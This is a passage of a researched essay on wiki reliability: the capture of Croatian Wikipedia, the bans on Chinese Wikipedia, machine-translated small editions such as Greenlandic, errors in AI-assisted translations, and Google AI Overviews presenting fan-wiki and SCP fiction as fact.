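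The Croatian article also gave professional historians' counts of the victims no more weight than the much lower estimates of known Holocaust and Jasenovac deniers. Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to give each view the weight it has in reliable sources, and deniers have almost none there, so this treatment was not neutral, though it could look that way. OBCT's *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, a 2018 article from an Italian research centre on the Balkans, describes even worse sourcing, with no academic literature and almost nothing but sensationalist articles from the right-wing press. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the page.

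The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists other examples from the assessment. One article claimed that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans. Others promoted a supposed "yugocommunist" conspiracy against the Croatian nation, or claimed that the EU had tricked Croatians into joining. The group also tried to work far-right theories such as "de-Croatisation" into hundreds of articles. These examples show that the distortion was serious and repeated, but not what share of the edition's roughly 200,000 articles it affected, and articles unrelated to politics or history may have been accurate.

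The Jasenovac article was easier to check than Zhemao's invented silver mine. A Croatian who could read English or German could find the accepted account in minutes, but would struggle to get it into the Croatian article.

It is less certain that the group was lying. *Wikipedia and Disinformation* (2025), a Croatian conference paper, notes that a disinformation campaign is extremely hard to prove because the proof has to establish intent. Some of these administrators may have believed what they wrote about Jasenovac, in which case it would not be a hoax. Their treatment of critics is better evidence of intent. The assessment's author concluded that they had "intentionally deflected legitimate concerns" by discrediting and bullying the people who raised them.

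### How the group took control

Kharazian and colleagues reconstructed the takeover mainly from interviews with editors. Most of the founders of Croatian Wikipedia became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. According to a founder of the Serbian edition, the new leader cared more about the cohesion of a core group than about writing an encyclopedia. For a time he was practically the only active bureaucrat, a user who can appoint and remove administrators, so anyone who wanted to become an administrator needed good relations with his circle.

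A second leader moved decisions off the site, to private chats on services such as Discord and Telegram. Members agreed on a position there, then presented it on the wiki as a consensus. A steward told the researchers that this leader installed friendly administrators and two checkusers, who can see the IP addresses behind accounts and so detect sockpuppets. One of the two checkusers later fabricated data to try to clear a member of the group.

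Administrators then used blocks against their critics. The edition had no written blocking policy, so few rules constrained them. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor described how administrators watched the list of recent changes, as patrollers ordinarily do, but repeatedly deleted legitimate material on LGBT subjects over technicalities of language or style.

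Many other editors stopped contributing because the edition had become hostile. Each block or departure also removed a possible vote against the group. For example, if 16 of an edition's 30 regular voters oppose the administrators and three of those 16 leave, the administrators win by 14 to 13. The Croatian group also commonly used sockpuppets to rig elections. Even an editor with majority support would have struggled to remove an administrator, since as late as June 2021 the Croatian edition's page on administrators described no procedure for removing one.

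One long-standing editor compared the administrators to medieval lords and said they feared only that another administrator might step in. Unlike the Scots teenager, the Croatian group needed administrator tools to keep its text in place for so long, because its critics would otherwise have been free to change it.

This account comes almost entirely from people who opposed the group or had no part in it. The researchers wrote to two former administrators who reportedly played key roles, but neither replied.

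### How it ended

Croatian editors had appealed to outsiders through requests for comment on Meta-Wiki, at least three of which dealt with nationalism or abuse by administrators. The early requests left the group in control. In November 2020 another request ended in a global ban for Kubura, the administrator Smallbones describes as the group's leader. One participant said Kubura had an "army of socks", meaning sockpuppet accounts.

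The Record credits the ban to the Foundation, but Smallbones credits the volunteers who took part in the request for comment. The second account is more likely, since Smallbones followed the process more closely, and Kharazian and colleagues also give volunteers most of the credit for the removals. The Foundation did get involved in 2020, after evidence emerged that Kubura had used sockpuppets to manipulate discussions and elections.

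Other members of the group also lost their administrator rights, and new people took over. By June 2021 editors were rewriting articles, and some who had left were coming back. The assessment warned that the work was unfinished and that the banned administrators might return under new accounts.

Repairing the rules took longer. By July 2022 the edition had basic rules on administrators' conduct, but at the end of October its blocking policy was still only a proposal. One new administrator said that fighting vandalism left little time for writing rules. Another editor told the researchers, "You can actually work now on Croatian Wikipedia". He said the new administrators had welcomed his article on the country's minority languages, which he thought he could not have written before.

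As of March 2026, the edition had 229,987 articles, 1,106 active users and 14 administrators, according to the encyclopedia entry *Croatian Wikipedia*. No one appears to have published a count of the distorted articles that editors have corrected.

### Four editions in closely related languages

Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are so similar that their speakers can read one another's Wikipedias, and a Serbo-Croatian edition serves speakers of all three. The 2021 assessment blamed the takeover partly on the split into separate editions, because editors could sort themselves by nationality and politics instead of having to agree on one text. Kharazian and colleagues thought this explanation incomplete, since the Serbian and Bosnian editions came out of the same split and apparently kept their independence.

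The researchers interviewed 15 people between April and October 2022, all but one by video. Five worked mainly on the Croatian edition, four on the Serbian and one on the English, and five had roles across many wikis. The calls averaged 67 minutes. They labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into themes and based their explanation on the themes.

| Edition | Articles | Active editors (monthly average since 2016) | Articles per active editor | Readers' devices per month |
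|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 213,000 | 181 | about 1,180 | 4 million |
| Serbian | 662,000 | 318 | about 2,080 | 4 million |
| Bosnian | 90,000 | 44 | about 2,050 | 1 million |
| Serbo-Croatian | 457,000 | 40 | about 11,400 | 2 million |

Croatian Wikipedia was the best staffed of the four editions, with the fewest articles per active editor, but some of its most powerful editors were protecting the errors.

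The researchers' explanation has three parts, and the first is an edition's value as a target. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia both had large audiences that cared about national history. The Bosnian edition had fewer readers, and interviewees described the Serbo-Croatian one as a refuge for people tired of nationalist disputes. Few people search for "Serbo-Croatian", so a nationalist would gain little by controlling that edition.

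The Croatian and Serbian editions differed in how easily newcomers could gain authority. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia gave administrator rights to people who stayed and edited for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. Its administrators soon included both liberals and right-wingers, who monitored one another. This openness could also have let in a hostile group, but Serbian editors wrote formal rules for when an administrator could block someone and how the community could remove an administrator. To vote, an editor needed an account at least three months old and a certain number of recent edits, which made sockpuppets harder to use. An incorporated local organisation, Wikimedia Serbia, brought more outside scrutiny, although such organisations don't usually interfere with articles.

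The explanation is plausible, but comparing two editions can't establish which difference mattered most. The Serbian edition was more open, had more rules, had a local organisation and drew on a larger population of speakers. Some of the Croatian edition's missing rules may also have resulted from the takeover, since administrators who benefit from having no limits are unlikely to write any. The testimony about the early years is better evidence on this point than the rule pages as they stood in 2021.

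The interviews are also limited as evidence. None of the researchers spoke the languages fluently, so they interviewed people in English and read discussion pages through Google Translate. They recruited nobody to represent the Bosnian or Serbo-Croatian edition and learned about both mostly from people who worked on the other two. In their review of the study, *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, Bri and Bayer (2024) also stress that the study is based on a single captured edition.

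Some people dispute that the neighbouring editions escaped capture. One reader of that review commented that Serbian Wikipedia "absolutely did not escape a similar fate", and according to The Record, the 2021 assessment pointed to possible far-right editing there as well. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* describes a group of Bosnian historians and political scientists who added well-sourced material to the Bosnian edition in 2021. Administrators deleted much of it, sometimes within seconds. Kharazian and colleagues accept that all four editions contain nationalist bias, and claim only that the Croatian edition alone lost complete control of its decision-making. An edition they classify as not captured may therefore still be inaccurate.

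### The Foundation's bans on the Chinese edition

In September 2021, three months after publishing the Croatian assessment, the Foundation intervened much more forcefully on Chinese Wikipedia. It banned seven mainland Chinese users from every Wikimedia site and removed the administrative rights of twelve others. Four of the twelve were among the edition's ten most active administrators.

The Foundation was investigating members of Wikimedians of Mainland China, a user group it had never recognised. It said that editors had tried to manipulate articles and administrator elections, and that other editors had suffered physical harm. Two months before the bans, Hong Kong Free Press had reported that members of the group threatened to report Hong Kong editors to a national security hotline. The Foundation spoke of "infiltration concerns" but did not accuse the Chinese government, and nobody has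 proven that the government directed the group. The group called the action baseless.

On the Croatian edition, volunteers publicly argued for a ban before the Foundation's expert examined the edition. On the Chinese edition, the Foundation's staff investigated internally and imposed the penalties. Keeping the investigation private was easier to justify there because witnesses could have been in danger, but other editors were less able to judge whether each penalty was fair.

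### Outside intervention and editorial independence

The case for intervention is that a captured edition can't be relied on to correct itself, because complaints go to the administrators they concern, who can block the person complaining. According to the 2021 assessment, requests for comment on Meta-Wiki had evidently failed, and the lack of another route was a significant weakness in the whole movement's governance. Eissfeldt admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks". The Foundation could have afforded an earlier review, since it had a surplus of about $13 million in 2013.

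The objection to intervention is that Wikipedia's independence depends on its owner staying out of articles. Maryana Iskander, who had recently been named to lead the Foundation, told the BBC after the Chinese bans that the Foundation plays no role in setting editorial policy. If its staff began ruling on Croatian history, they would be judging disputes in a language that few of them read, and later managers could misuse that power. A government that disliked an article could also press the Foundation to change it. Intervention can drive editors to other projects as well. Some of the banned Chinese editors set out to build a rival encyclopedia under government oversight, and one of them said in December 2021 that more than 40 Chinese Wikipedia editors had joined it.

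This objection is much weaker if outsiders judge conduct rather than content. A steward who knows no Croatian can establish that one person voted from several accounts, or that a block had no basis in any rule. But a group that took over an edition with real people's votes and polite deletions might break no conduct rule, and its articles could be just as false. The Foundation said the Croatian group appeared to consist partly of real-life friends and political allies, so it might have won some elections without cheating.

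The 2021 assessment was a compromise in which an outsider publicly judged the content but had no power to change it. Its author recommended that the Croatian community strengthen its own rules, choose administrators jointly with the related editions and consider merging with them. Joint elections would have made it harder for a few dozen people to take over an edition. A merger is more contentious because many Croats and Serbs regard their languages as separate. The Croatian edition was still separate in 2026.

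Bri and Bayer wonder whether a shared edition might have prevented the takeover. They point to Chinese Wikipedia, whose editors chose early on to keep one edition for mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Software converts the text between writing systems, and a policy discourages writing from one region's point of view. But the 2021 bans there suggest sharing an edition doesn't stop a faction from trying to control it.

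In the discussion below his article, Smallbones said that volunteers deserved the credit for freeing the Croatian edition. He thought the assessment would be more useful in the next similar case, which might take three or four years to resolve instead of ten.

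## Greenlandic and other small editions filled by machine translation

Kenneth Wehr, a German who moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, deleted almost everything in the Greenlandic Wikipedia after taking it over in about 2021. He thought the edition could survive only if he cleared it out, according to *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025).

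The edition then had about 1,500 articles, nearly all written by people who did not speak Greenlandic. A growing number were machine translations that contributors had pasted in and could not check. The articles had basic grammatical mistakes, meaningless words and sometimes random strings of letters, and one gave Canada's population as 41.

Greenlandic is difficult for translation software because one long word often expresses what takes a whole sentence in English, and because there is little Greenlandic text online to train on. The language's roughly 60,000 speakers could have spotted the errors at once, but hardly any of them edited the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

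### Closing the edition

People kept adding machine-translated text after Wehr's deletions. On 12 September 2025 Wikimedia's Language Committee, which handles the opening and closing of editions, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. In its decision, recorded in Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), the committee noted that only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades and that the edition had barely grown in five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. The machine-translated text came first from experimental Greenlandic translators and more recently from tools such as Google Translate. The edition's only active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to keep finding and deleting it.

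The committee feared that the nonsense "could misrepresent the language", but cited no case of a learner or a program picking up bad Greenlandic from the site. It also mentioned a "seemingly negative attitude" towards the project in Greenland, without saying how it had gauged opinion there. The lack of a community was better documented than either of these reasons.

The Greenlandic edition closed on 27 September 2025, the same day as the edition in Cree, an Indigenous language of Canada. The committee wanted any remaining Greenlandic content moved to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop trial editions, so that a future community could use it. In late 2026 the Greenlandic edition was still closed and had no articles.

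More than 100 people had offered to help rewrite Scots Wikipedia, but the Greenlandic edition had almost nobody besides one qualified administrator. That administrator could delete bad articles but couldn't write an encyclopedia alone.

### How much of other editions is machine translation

Volunteers on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that an estimated 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages had machine-translated portions.

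The Inuktitut edition is not necessarily worse than the African ones, because the figures measure different things. The African estimates cover whole editions and count articles that nobody has corrected. The Inuktitut figure leaves out pages of only a few sentences and counts any other page that is even partly machine-translated.

The volunteers knew their languages and had presumably seen many of the articles. But people who repair bad translations see a higher proportion of them than a random sample would contain, so they may overestimate the share. An audit avoids this bias if the auditor chooses pages systematically, though distinguishing machine translation from weak human writing still takes judgement. The estimates are good evidence that machine translation is a large problem in these five editions, but they don't give a rate for small editions in general.

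### How translation creates false facts

The Scots articles were mostly accurate but written in bad Scots, whereas machine translation can also introduce factual errors. Canada has about 41 million people, so the translation probably dropped the word "million" from a correct figure in the Greenlandic entry.

A bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator from early 2026 describes another such error, in which automatic translation turned "Turkey" into "Peru". The report does not name the language, but a likely candidate is Portuguese, in which the bird is called "peru" and the country "Turquia". If so, the program mistook the country for the bird, and the same mistake would turn a sentence about Turkey's exports into a grammatical sentence about Peru's exports.

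A developer closed the report because it did not say which translation program was responsible. He added that even with that information, "there usually is nothing we can do" about the output. Wikimedia's developers often rely on other organisations' translation programs, so an editor has to correct the sentence by hand on each page where it appears.

A fluent reader can tell from bad grammar that something is wrong, but a grammatical sentence with "Peru" in place of "Turkey" has no such sign. As translation software becomes more fluent, more of the remaining errors may be of this kind.

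### What paid translators corrected

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI, tried to measure how much correction the AI translations need. In about three years, 80 translators published 10,000 articles through OKA. They choose an article, generate a draft, check it against the sources and publish it under their own accounts.

In late 2025, OKA studied 119 articles in 10 language pairs, with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association. OKA recorded 1,068 hours of work and compared each AI draft with the article the translator published. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reported the results on Diff.

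| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI-generated text that translators changed before publication | 27% |
| Corrections that fixed problems the AI had introduced | 74% |
| Corrections that fixed weaknesses already in the source article | 26% |
| Errors that altered the meaning of the original | 5–6% |

The 5% figure is a share of the errors, not of all sentences. In a draft with 40 errors, about two would change what the article claimed, and the other 38 would be problems such as awkward wording or formatting. Zimmermann concluded that nobody should publish the drafts without review.

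The study could count only the errors that translators noticed. If a translator missed a wrong date, it would appear in both the draft and the published article, and the comparison would show no correction. The results therefore show how much work the drafts needed, but not how accurate the finished articles were.

The translators in the study may also have worked more slowly than usual, averaging about nine hours per article. OKA advertised a job translating 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on length, for up to 40 hours' work, which allows two to eight hours for each. The articles in the study may have been long, and Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour and sets no quotas. But a translator with two hours per article would have much less time to open every cited book.

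The results probably understate the problem for languages like Greenlandic. About half of OKA's articles are in Spanish or Portuguese, which have an enormous amount of text for training translation software.

### The dispute on English Wikipedia

In 2026 editors on English Wikipedia examined OKA's translations and found errors that had survived the translators' review. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, French nobles, that cited a page of a book for the family's origins. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found that it did not mention the family. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, Lebleu found whole paragraphs that cited unrelated material. Other translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences.

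Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list to avoid picking only the worst. The sample was small and not random, but finding problems did not take a long search.

Zimmermann replied that editors had flagged well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 articles for such problems, and that most of the flagged articles had errors in only a small part. He argued that if the problems were systematic, editors would have deleted many articles or suspended many translators.

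Both accounts could be right. Editors can flag only the articles they have checked. If they had checked 200 of the 10,000 articles and found problems in 50, they would have flagged 0.5% of all articles but 25% of those they checked. Without knowing how many articles editors checked, nobody can turn Zimmermann's figure into an error rate.

Zimmermann regards the most serious case as an editorial failure. A translator had added material not in the original, including an irrelevant citation, and Zimmermann thinks the AI draft made the bad addition easier to miss. His explanation is plausible, and it implies that a more accurate translation program would not necessarily have prevented the error. He also acknowledged that some translators clearly had not read their own output.

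The English edition's editors decided to block individual OKA translators rather than ban OKA. A translator is blocked for adding more text that its sources do not support after receiving four justified warnings for this within six months. Other editors may delete a blocked translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. OKA told its translators to leave out any sentence whose sources they had not checked, and began testing a second AI model that compares each translation with the original.

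An edition with a few dozen active editors would struggle to enforce a rule like this.

### The feedback loop

MIT Technology Review describes a "doom spiral" in which bad translations on Wikipedia become training data for the programs that produce the next translations. The evidence is stronger for some of its four steps than for others.

| Step | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A program translates badly into a small language | Examples from Greenlandic and other editions | Observed, without an error rate |
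| People publish the text uncorrected | Volunteers' estimates and the Inuktitut audit | Estimated |
| Developers train new models on those pages | Known training sets and estimates of Wikipedia's share | Documented for some models |
| The new models translate worse as a result | Reasoning from the earlier steps | Inferred |

The third step matters most in languages with little other text online. The magazine cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for models translating some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. It also cites German researchers who found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source of text for 27 languages. If Wikipedia supplied half of a program's training text in a language, and half of that edition were uncorrected machine translation, a quarter of the training text would be the output of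 earlier programs. In English, the same number of bad articles would be a tiny share of the billions of sentences available.

Developers of commercial models usually keep their training data secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether a particular translation model learned from a particular Wikipedia edition. The developers may also have removed the worst pages before training.

The last step, from bad Wikipedia articles to mistakes by AI tools, is the least certain. The magazine reports that Google Translate gave "June" for the word for January in Fulfulde, a language spoken across West Africa, while ChatGPT suggested August or September. These are serious mistakes, but bad Wikipedia articles may not have caused them. A program trained on too little Fulfulde, good or bad, could do just as badly.

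Another possible cause, which removing every bad Wikipedia article would not fix, is the way models split text into short pieces called tokens. The July 2026 talk on Diff cites Petrov and colleagues (2023), who found that the same content can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The talk lists lower accuracy among the practical effects.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a translation program, one with the machine-translated articles and one without, and ask fluent speakers to compare the results. The magazine does not report such a test. It is still reasonable to think that the bad articles make translation worse, since a program trained on nonsense will tend to reproduce some of it. The stronger claim, that translation into these languages gets worse with each round, requires measurements over time, because better methods or new text from outside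 Wikipedia could improve a program even while the articles deteriorate.

### Inari Saami

Only a few hundred people, in northern Finland, speak Inari Saami, but MIT Technology Review presents the language's Wikipedia as a success. A fluent speaker copy-edits every article, and the people who run the edition treat it as a way to keep the written language in use.

The Inari Saami edition opened in October 2020 and had 6,764 articles and 18 active users in late 2026. That is about 376 articles per active user, almost the same as on the Gujarati edition. Greenlandic has more than a hundred times as many speakers as Inari Saami, yet the Greenlandic edition failed. So a small edition can succeed without a large population of speakers, as long as some of them read the articles.

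It also helps if the edition grows no faster than its editors can read. Inari Saami Wikipedia has gained about three or four articles a day since it opened, a number that a few committed people could check. Someone with a translation program could produce that many in minutes.

### Do deletion rates measure quality?

The Wikimedia Foundation's own translation tool, Content Translation, produces a draft, and an editor decides what to keep. One of the translation services it uses is MinT, which the Foundation launched in 2023. MinT uses openly available translation models and covers more than 200 languages, over 70 of which had no machine translation before.

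The number of articles made with Content Translation on Indian-language Wikipedias rose from under 11,000 to 59,641 in three years. Editors delete these articles less often than articles written from scratch. The talk on Diff summarises both findings from a May 2025 post but does not give the deletion rates. The talk's author credits human editors for the tool's success and thinks quality would collapse without them.

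The lower deletion rate is evidence against treating all machine translation as a threat, but an article is deleted only if someone notices a problem and acts. Suppose 20 of every 100 new articles on a busy edition are bad and its editors delete 18 of them, while 60 of every 100 on a quiet edition are bad and its editors delete six. The quiet edition would have a third of the busy edition's deletion rate, but 54 of its bad articles would remain, compared with two on the busy edition.

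The Foundation's finding is less open to this objection because the Foundation compared two kinds of articles on the same group of editions. A shortage of reviewers would lower the deletion rate for both. The comparison would still be misleading if reviewers caught bad translations less often than other bad articles, which seems likely. Editors commonly delete new articles because they are advertisements, tests or pages about people too obscure to qualify. A translated article usually has a suitable subject, a normal layout and a list of references, since someone has already written it for another edition. It can pass a quick check even if "Turkey" has been mistranslated as "Peru".

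So the lower rate probably shows that people who use the tool create fewer unsuitable articles, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the sentences are true. The same limit applies to Zimmermann's argument that editors would have deleted OKA's articles on a large scale if they were unreliable. That argument is somewhat convincing for English Wikipedia, where people were checking the articles, but less so for an edition where few people check translations.

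The Greenlandic edition shows most clearly that an article can survive without being reliable. The articles Wehr deleted had all stayed up until he arrived, some probably for many years, because nobody who could read Greenlandic was checking them.

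## Fan and community wikis whose fiction is reported as fact

A wiki page can mislead people even when its authors have done nothing wrong. Fans on Idea Wiki, a site hosted by Fandom, write encyclopedia articles about films, games and television series that they have made up. They call this material fanon, as opposed to canon, the work of the official creators. In 2024 Google Search presented at least two of their inventions as real products. In 2026 it did much the same with a collection of horror stories.

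### A release date for Bugsnax 2

Bugsnax is a video game by the studio Young Horses. In September 2024 the studio's president, Philip Tibitoski, complained that children were expecting a sequel that nobody was making. A reporter then searched Google for "bugsnax 2 release date" and "is there a bugsnax 2 coming out", according to PC Gamer's *Google results insist a Bugsnax sequel is coming out next month* (2024). The answer at the top of the results began "Bugsnax 2 the City is an American puzzle game developed by Young Horses" and gave a release date of 15 October 2024.

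The sentence came from an article on Idea Wiki. The wiki's home page said at the time that its contents "include potential sequels and new series that have yet to exist", but the search result did not include that statement.

At least one person seems to have believed it. Tibitoski posted a seven-year-old's review of the original game, which ended, "I might talk to you soon when Bugsnax 2 The City is out." The child may not have got this directly from Google, but the subtitle suggests that it originally came from the Idea Wiki article.

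Tibitoski blamed AI, but PC Gamer identified the result as a featured snippet, an older Google feature that quotes a passage from one web page above the ordinary results. The snippet repeated the article's claim unchanged, but Google was mistaken to use that article to answer a question about the real world.

### A summary of Encanto 2

Three months later, a newer Google feature, AI Overviews, which uses a language model to summarise search results, presented fiction from the same wiki as fact. Jason Schreier, a journalist, was about to tell his children that Disney's 2021 film Encanto had a sequel when he realised that it did not. Willison got the same result by searching for "encanto 2" (*Google search hallucinates Encanto 2*).

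The Overview described a film called Encanto 2: A New Generation, included a plot about the heroine's grandson José, and named two directors. It listed the film as "scheduled for release" on 25 August 2024, although that date had passed four months earlier.

Those details match Idea Wiki's *Encanto 2*, which mixes real people with invented events, as Zhemao's articles on Russia did. It names the original film's directors and songwriter, casts the singer Gloria Estefan as an elderly Mirabel, and quotes someone on how readily the songwriter agreed to take part. Nothing in the text identifies the film as imaginary. A careful reader might wonder why the article gives a running time of 115 minutes but has only "TBA" under plot, release and reception. In March 2026 it still listed August 2024 as a future release date.

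Willison worked out what had happened only after clicking "Show more". The Overview's sources also included an article about fan art and a news item based on a short quotation from one of the directors. The expanded text said the director had hinted that a sequel "may be in the works", which makes little sense for a film with a cast and a release date. The model had apparently combined the sources without detecting the contradiction between them.

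Some readers objected to the word "hallucination", because the model had correctly summarised the documents it received. Willison accepted that this was not the usual kind of hallucination, in which a model produces a falsehood from its own imperfect memory. He called it a bug in the wider system, which should be designed to handle searches for sequels that don't exist. The objection affects what Google would need to fix, because a model that summarised more faithfully would have repeated the invented release date just as confidently.

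An AI Overview also gave 2027 as the release date for a sequel to the Pixar film Luca, according to The Mary Sue's *Will there be 'Luca 2'?*. The source of that date is unclear and may not be a fan wiki.

### SCP horror stories as case files

The SCP Foundation is a collaborative fiction project about a secret organisation that captures supernatural objects and creatures. Each entry imitates one of the organisation's files, and the site has a prominent disclaimer that the entries are fiction.

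In June 2026, people on social media noticed that searching Google for "SCP-426" produced an AI Overview that began "Hello, I am SCP-426, an ordinary four-slice retro toaster". In the story, anyone who mentions the toaster speaks as if they were the toaster. The entry is therefore written in the first person, and the model probably copied its style.

In *Google's AI Overviews Feature Is Telling Users That SCP Horror Fiction Entities*, a report for the technology site Futurism, Dupré found at least 20 searches in which AI Overviews presented SCP stories as fact. For "SCP-565", Google described "an anomalous, ambulatory human head that behaves like a coral crab". The Overview named the dead man the head came from, mentioned DNA and dental records, and recommended the "official SCP-565 Document" for further reading. It did not mention fiction or even "lore". A repeat of the same search led to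 an animated video that Google called "highly accurate".

Some of the other Overviews referred to "lore" or to the SCP "universe", which a fan would understand as signs of fiction, but very few called anything fictional. Dupré does not give the total number of searches, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 20 cases.

These errors are also less clear-cut than the one about Bugsnax, because someone who types "SCP-565" may only want the story, whereas someone who asks whether a game is coming out wants to know about the real world. Dupré acknowledges that most people searching for these codes are probably fans. She is concerned about children who have seen a frightening reference online and want to know whether it is real. They need the word "fictional", which an encyclopedia would normally put in the first sentence.

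Pranob Mehrotra of Digital Trends later repeated some of the searches. 24 Канал, a Ukrainian news outlet, reported in its Russian-language article *AI Overviews попал в ловушку фан-фантастики* that searching for "SCP-565" no longer produced an Overview. AI Mode, Google's separate chat-like search, labeled SCP-565 a "fictional anomaly". Searches for other SCP entries did not reproduce the errors either.

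Other accounts of the recheck differ. WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* mentions only one Overview that could not be reproduced. The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* (2026) reports that some searches now carried the label "fictional".

This casts little doubt on the original findings, because Google's answers can change between identical searches. It is unclear whether Google fixed anything. If it simply stopped showing an Overview for some SCP codes, the error would disappear without the system getting better at recognising fiction. Google had not replied to Futurism's questions when the report came out.

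The Next Web also cites an estimate that AI Overviews are accurate about 91% of the time. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) explains that the figure comes from the company Oumi, which checked 4,326 Google searches in October and again in February. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google objected that Oumi had used one AI model to grade another, on a benchmark with wrong answers in it.

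Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of how well a system handles fan wikis. The benchmark, OpenAI's SimpleQA, consists of short factual questions that each have one correct answer. Bugsnax 2 has no correct release date, so a system could do well on SimpleQA and still report Idea Wiki's fiction as fact.

### Where the fiction notice gets lost

In January 2026 the front page of Idea Wiki had a disclaimer that "Absolutely none of the things mentioned here are real". This is blunter than the 2024 wording, but it would not have prevented either mistake, because each article is on its own page. A search for "encanto 2" finds the article about Encanto 2 rather than the front page, which has no text about it. The retrieval system then gives the model the passage from the article that best fits the question, without the disclaimer.

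The passage then looks factual because its author wrote it as an encyclopedia entry. Most fanon wikis are encyclopedias of fans' ideas rather than collections of stories, according to Fanlore's *Fanon Wiki*. On 22 January 2026, for instance, an Idea Wiki user created an article describing Ornate as a video game developer founded in 1989 and based in Philadelphia. The company appears to be invented, but an article about a real company would give the same kinds of details. Such an article also competes with few other pages in search results, since studios, for example, rarely publish pages about sequels they are not making.

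SCP entries have the same effect but are written as secret files. The SCP Foundation's *SCP-863* begins with a picture of a creature in its enclosure, followed by an item number, a safety class and instructions for keeping the creature in a space two metres square. A notice at that point saying the entry is fiction would spoil the pretence.

Idea Wiki puts a "Non-Fanon" tag on some articles about subjects that fans did not invent. Of the 24 new articles listed for 22 January, three opened with the tag. One was about Rie Mimura, a living Japanese actress, and the other two were about characters from Marvel and DC comics, including a fictional species of alien, so the tag does not show that a subject is real. Invented sequels get no tag, because invention is the normal case on this wiki. But a program could not assume that every untagged article was invented, because a new biography of Joseph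 Fiennes, a real English actor, also opened without the tag.

A banner on every page can also fail to warn readers if it is written for editors. On the Fanon Wiki, the banner above an entry for a film called New York City 2 tells editors to read the wiki's policy before they create articles. The credits below it start with Carlos Saldanha, a real director. The word "fanon" in the banner is a clue that the entry is fiction, but only for readers who know what the word means.

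A person who opens one of these pages has other clues, such as the site's name and its links to other unlikely films. WinBuzzer points out that ordinary search results preserve some of these clues by showing the site's name, the page title and the neighbouring links. A generated answer combines everything into a few sentences, and the reader may never see where they came from. In the Encanto Overview, the link to Idea Wiki was easy to miss.

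A search company could try to track which sites publish invented material. Fandom has a category for fanon wikis, and most wikis about official works forbid fan inventions, so sorting by wiki would help. Idea Wiki shares Fandom's domain with many wikis that try to be accurate about real games, so sorting by domain would not work. Some wikis contain both official and fan-invented material. Fanlore gives the example of the Avatar Wiki, which merged with its fanon counterpart in 2009.

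The same loss can happen when someone collects text to train a model. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, has SCP entries in two columns, one for a description and one for the full text. The description of SCP-4863 is cut off after "a perceptual phenomenon experienced by human subjects in a 0." The original sentence continues with a distance of 0.31 astronomical units from the Sun, so a program seems to have mistaken the decimal point for a full stop. Neither column of that row labels the entry as fiction. A developer who downloaded the dataset on purpose would know that the entries were fiction, but a model trained on the rows would have only their style as evidence.

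### Invented sequels and deliberate lies

More patrolling would not have kept the Encanto article off Idea Wiki, because the article broke none of the wiki's rules and administrators had no reason to remove it. The site is well staffed by fan-wiki standards. In January 2026 it had 137,630 articles and 546 active users, or about 252 articles per user, a lower ratio than the Gujarati Wikipedia's. Ten of the 14 administrators listed on its front page were active. Tibitoski, likewise, could complain only about Google's use of an honest page.

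Zhemao, by contrast, put her false claim about a silver mine on a site whose readers expected facts, so there was no disclaimer to lose. Someone could do the same on a fan wiki that tries to be accurate, for example by inventing a secret level in a real game. Readers would find that harder to spot than Idea Wiki's inventions, but an editor who had played the game could check and revert it.

Deliberate falsehoods have reached AI Overviews by other routes. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an Oregon man, Daejon Love, allegedly posed on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured football player for the San Francisco 49ers. The FBI alleges that he and an accomplice defrauded at least 26 women of about $1.3 million. According to court documents, when some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up, search engines and AI "occasionally stated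 that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". He also posted a screenshot of an AI Overview that described him as one of the team's wide receivers. Google had picked up his own claims, which he could then present as independent confirmation.

In one harmless example, the American novelist Chuck Wendig, who does not own a cat, got a Google AI Overview to say he had one that spoke limited Cantonese. This took him only weeks in January 2026, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb*.

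Love used social media and Wendig used his blog, where only the person who posted a claim can correct it. On a wiki, other people can fix an error too, provided that some who know the subject are still active there.

### How a wiki loses its reviewers

The editors of a niche wiki can leave its host as a group. They can usually take a copy of the text, because wikis tend to use licences that allow copying, but they can't make the old host delete its version. The best-known example is the Minecraft Wiki, an encyclopedia about the video game. Most of the dates below come from Fandom's history of the wiki, and the July 2023 date comes from Minecraft Wiki (2023), the editors' own discussion of leaving.

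| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Fandom announces its purchase of Gamepedia, the wiki's host |
| March 2021 | An older Minecraft wiki on Fandom is archived after a merger with this one |
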